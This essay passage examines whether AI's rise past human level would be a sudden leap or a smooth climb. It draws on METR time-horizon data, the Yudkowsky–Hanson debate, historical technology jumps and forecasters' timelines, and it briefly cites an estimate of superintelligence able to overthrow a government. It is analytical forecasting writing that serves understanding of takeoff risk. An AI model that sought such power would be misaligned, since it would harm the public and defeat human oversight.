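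Systems that try to improve themselves without people still tend to stall, as the self-teaching methods did. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people designed (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains aren't yet large enough for an explosion but are probably getting close. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, which puts an explosion further away. Neither view rests on a direct measurement of $r$ inside a leading company, where the relevant records are mostly private. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making developers report how automated their research is and how fast their algorithms are improving. A good estimate of $r$ would also need figures on how developers divide their research spending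 between staff, experiments and running AI workers.

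## Would the step past human level be a sudden leap?

AI research that builds on its own results could take machines far past human level even if no model were much better than the one before. People call this a leap, but the word also has two other meanings, and evidence for one kind of leap may have little bearing on the others.

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far larger than expected from the previous trend, such as a new model that brings twenty years' worth of progress at once. In a fast but smooth rise, each model is somewhat better than the last, and new models arrive in quick succession. The effects can also jump when capability doesn't. A car that needs its driver to take over once an hour still needs a driver, and so does one that needs help once a week. When the car improves enough to need no driver, the taxi business changes within a few years, even though the software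 improved at the same pace throughout.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent training on human preferences, defined the speed of change by its economic effects. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

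### The choice of measure

Measuring the size of a leap requires a scale whose units are the same size throughout, like degrees Celsius. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

Suppose that an AI system makes a fatal mistake at each step of a task with probability $q$. The longest task that it finishes half the time has

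$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{0.69}{q}$$

steps. At an error rate of 2 per cent, that is 34 steps. At 0.1 per cent it is 693. On a graph of accuracy per step, the system has crept up from 98 to 99.9 per cent, while on a graph of task length it has improved twentyfold. If the last 0.1 per cent of errors disappeared, the second graph would go to infinity.

Other measures hide jumps. Once a model scores 98 per cent on an exam, a vastly better model can gain only two points.

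### Chimpanzees and people

The best-known argument for a jump comes from evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same basic layout. Yet humans can travel to the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as sticks for catching termites. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky took this as evidence that modest changes to a brain's size and design can produce enormous gains in ability, and that natural selection made these changes without any sign that the next improvement was getting harder. A modest change to an AI system's design might likewise make it far more capable.

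Christiano replies that chimpanzees' slight talent for technology was a by-product of selection for other things, so many easy improvements remained when technology began to matter for survival. AI developers, by contrast, constantly work on useful abilities and sell each partial success. He expects them to make the easy improvements along the way, which would make the rise smoother.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that individual brainpower explains most of the difference. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes tests that researchers gave to apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but did far better at learning from a demonstration. Henrich also tells of an isolated Inuit group in north-western Greenland that lost many of its older members to an epidemic in the 1820s.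 The survivors had the same brains as their parents, but they could no longer make kayaks or bows. They regained these skills some forty years later, when other Inuit visited.

A simple model shows how much this kind of accumulation depends on accurate copying. Let each generation pass on a fraction $s$ of what it knows and discover an amount $a$ of its own. Knowledge then settles at

$$K=\frac{a}{1-s}.$$

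If half of a society's knowledge survives each generation, the society never knows more than two generations' worth of discoveries. The limit rises to ten generations' worth if 90 per cent survives and a hundred if 99 per cent does, and with perfect copying there is no limit. A gradual improvement in the ability to learn from others could therefore produce an abrupt change in results. Brains still matter in this account, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk, but they matter mostly because they determine what an animal can learn from others.

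The two explanations lead to different expectations about machines, which start with nearly everything people have written. If brain design mattered most, an AI system that has read all this and still falls short of the best scientists must be missing something in its design, and a small fix might produce a huge gain. If accumulated culture mattered most, machines have already had the one-time gain of absorbing thousands of years of it in a single training run.

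But the cultural explanation still allows for a sudden leap. Today's models lose most of what they work out in use, even though computers can copy information perfectly. If a population of AI systems kept and shared everything its members learned, it would cross the same threshold as early humans did, with a much better way of copying knowledge. On Henrich's view, this would matter more than making an individual machine smarter.

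### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single small project might find a few key insights, after which its AI would improve itself and overtake the rest of the world before anyone could react. Hanson thought innovation almost always comes from many small improvements, spread over many firms that copy and trade with one another, so nobody gets very far ahead. He also expected an intelligent system to need a huge stock of detailed knowledge more than a brilliant design.

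Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Another speedup of that size, by a factor of 60 to 250, would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. So both men thought extremely fast change was possible, but they disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

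In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a sudden leap, because a fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of human play within days without learning from any of it. Hanson answered that one board game was weak evidence about tasks in general.

Language models have since partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general design turned out to handle law, chemistry and programming, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to an economy of specialised tools. But it took enormous amounts of human text, thousands of researchers and a great deal of money, and several companies have stayed close to one another throughout, which looks like the world Hanson described. Experience hasn't yet tested whether that will continue once AI does most of the research.

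### Jumps in the history of technology

If sudden jumps have been common in other technologies, we have more reason to expect one in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 case studies, ranging from the size of ships to the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress.

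Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are an example of a technology that improved in a sudden leap. Between 1911 and 1973, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero, or roughly 0.3 degrees a year. In 1987 the record rose from about 40 degrees to over 90, an increase that would have taken more than 160 years at the old rate.

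| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a substantial jump | 20 |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 |
| Substantial jumps in all | 88 |
| Large jumps in all | 39 |
| Events that caused a large jump and a clear break with the trend | 10 |

The last row matters most, because a sparse or noisy record can make an ordinary advance look like a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that each of the ten events added more to some measure than another century of the old trend would have. The events include the first atomic bombs and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

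Even ten overstates how common large jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts (2019) picked trends that already looked likely to contain them. AI Impacts (2015) treats the result as a loose upper bound on how often they happen. Large jumps are rare, so anyone who expects one at a particular moment needs a specific reason. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had one, because they were tapping a new source of energy. The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The bomb was a huge advance in energy per kilogram of explosive, but the first ones cost so much that the gain per dollar was far less clear.

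### From amateur to champion

Chess programs took about thirty years to get from the level of an ordinary tournament player to that of the world champion. Mac Hack, the first program to compete in human tournaments, had a rating of around 1,500 in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which took a rating of about 2,800. That is an average gain of 43 points a year. A player who is $d$ rating points ahead can expect to score

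$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. Someone 200 points behind scores 0.24, and someone 200 points ahead scores 0.76. At 43 points a year, a program needs about nine years to get from one to the other. The title of best player in the world changed hands in a single match, but nothing unusual happened to the programs that year.

Go programs, by contrast, improved suddenly after decades of slow progress. A program could beat a complete beginner in 1968, but as late as 2013, one of the best programs beat a retired professional only with a head start of four stones. AlphaGo beat the European champion without a head start in October 2015, and Lee Sedol five months later. It also won 494 of 495 test games against other Go programs. The jump happened when a well-funded company applied neural networks and a lot of computing power to a problem that few people had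 been working on. Frontier AI now attracts more money and talent than almost any other field, so there should be fewer jumps of this kind left to make.

In 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero then went from random moves to playing better than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. A learning program passes through the range of human skill quickly in training, but we can infer little from that about how long people need to invent the program. When games are used as evidence, research time seems the better guide to when a new ability will first appear, and training time to how quickly a known method can bring a system up to it.

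### Superhuman as a group

Even without a sudden jump in ability, the first human-level system might amount to something superhuman soon after it arrived. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform anything that exists. A quality superintelligence, the only one of the three that needs a better kind of mind, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

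Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds gain from more computing power:

- taking in and producing information faster, since a model can already read several books in seconds
- faster internal processing
- a larger working memory and better recall
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- exact copying of a mind together with its memories
- direct sharing of experience between copies

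The step could be sudden without any new insight about intelligence. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could immediately run a great many copies of it. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. The number of capable researchers in the world would jump, even if the model's ability had risen gradually.

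Shared memory could also help in fields where human experts perform surprisingly poorly. Sotala cites research by James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists become experts, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists mostly don't. The difference is largely due to feedback. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a parole officer handles a limited number of people and may never learn what happened to them. Copies that worked on every case in a country and pooled the results would get far more feedback than any one officer, though they would still have to wait for the outcomes.

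The effect would be weaker because identical copies share their blind spots and can't speed up experiments that must be done one after another. The first systems may also be too expensive to run in large numbers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. An ability that starts out this expensive would spread through the economy over several years. They think a series of upheavals in different fields is more likely than a single sudden change when human-level AI appears.

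### Is intelligence one scale?

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects the idea of a step past human level because it assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale, on which machines are about to pass people. Kelly sees intelligence as many separate abilities that trade off against one another. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator has long been better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly argues that a mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a specialist, and that machines will become different from us instead of superior. Kelly makes a similar point about physical strength, since machines as a class outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything a body can do.

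Much of this is right, and it explains why nobody can name the day on which AI reaches human level. But it doesn't rule out superintelligence, which is usually defined as beating humans at every item on a long list of tasks. That comparison doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. The trade-offs Kelly describes apply when computing resources are fixed. On a small computer, better chess may mean worse translation, while a computer with a thousand times the memory can be better at both.

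Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't be the maximum, or close to it. Human ability clearly wasn't the maximum in chess or Go. For prediction in general, Sotala points out that the existence of limits doesn't mean people are anywhere near them.

Today's systems look more like Kelly's picture than like a ladder. OpenAI reported that its agents, working on their own, completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching a run and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works. None, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

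Uneven abilities make the arrival of human-level AI more gradual, since machines take over one task at a time, but they can also make the end abrupt. In work such as AI research, the tasks that people still have to do can limit overall progress until machines learn to do them. A modest improvement in the machines' weakest skill would then have a much larger effect than all the improvements in stronger skills just before it.

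### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measure of progress tries to get round the lack of a scale by using human working time. METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve such as

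$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/T)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $T$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off with length. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person just under seven hours. The horizon is not the length of time that the model works, and models often finish much sooner than people would.

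In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which had already reported the tenfold pace for early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but this hadn't happened by November 2026.

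This rise looks fast and smooth, though the smoothness depends partly on the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates are also less precise for long time horizons, where there are few tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

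A bigger question is how far the result applies to other work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The models did worse when METR tried tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

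Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts METR's graph with records of how AI performs inside companies. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Naam concludes that forecasts based on the graph are badly wrong and getting worse. The gap is real, but the same records show fast progress. Success on those tasks doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent by October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

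### One jump or a steeper slope?

In November 2026 METR also published the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether progress has sped up. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. They saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

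Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

The few points that Anthropic allowed METR to publish fit more than one explanation. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could see a single step up when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that view hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data well. A jump that came from building a larger model would happen once, while a steeper slope would keep adding to the lead. Figures for a few more models should show which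 it was, if the companies release them.

The evidence for acceleration also comes mostly from fields where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a faster pace on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### What forecasters expect

METR's report changed several people's minds. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose median date for an AI system that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Christiano, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate its own development. Others have longer timelines, including Hassabis (reported by the Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon'*,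 2026), his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg (reported by Digg in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026), and the researcher Ege Erdil (on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

| Forecaster (autumn 2026) | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
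| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly what people can typically do | 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
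| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the different thresholds in the middle column. Legg's is far below Patel's, so Legg could be right about 2028 and Patel about 2030 with no leap in between. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree more deeply about how much a system that excels at checkable tasks still lacks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even the people who worry most about AI usually think extreme dangers are a few years away, not a few months. thezvi thinks an automated AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

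Christiano's estimate, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), is striking because he was long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. He may still expect smooth progress, since a loop of AI research could produce superintelligence within a year without a sudden jump in any measure. But world output would not have doubled over four years beforehand, so if machines then doubled it within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own 2018 definition.
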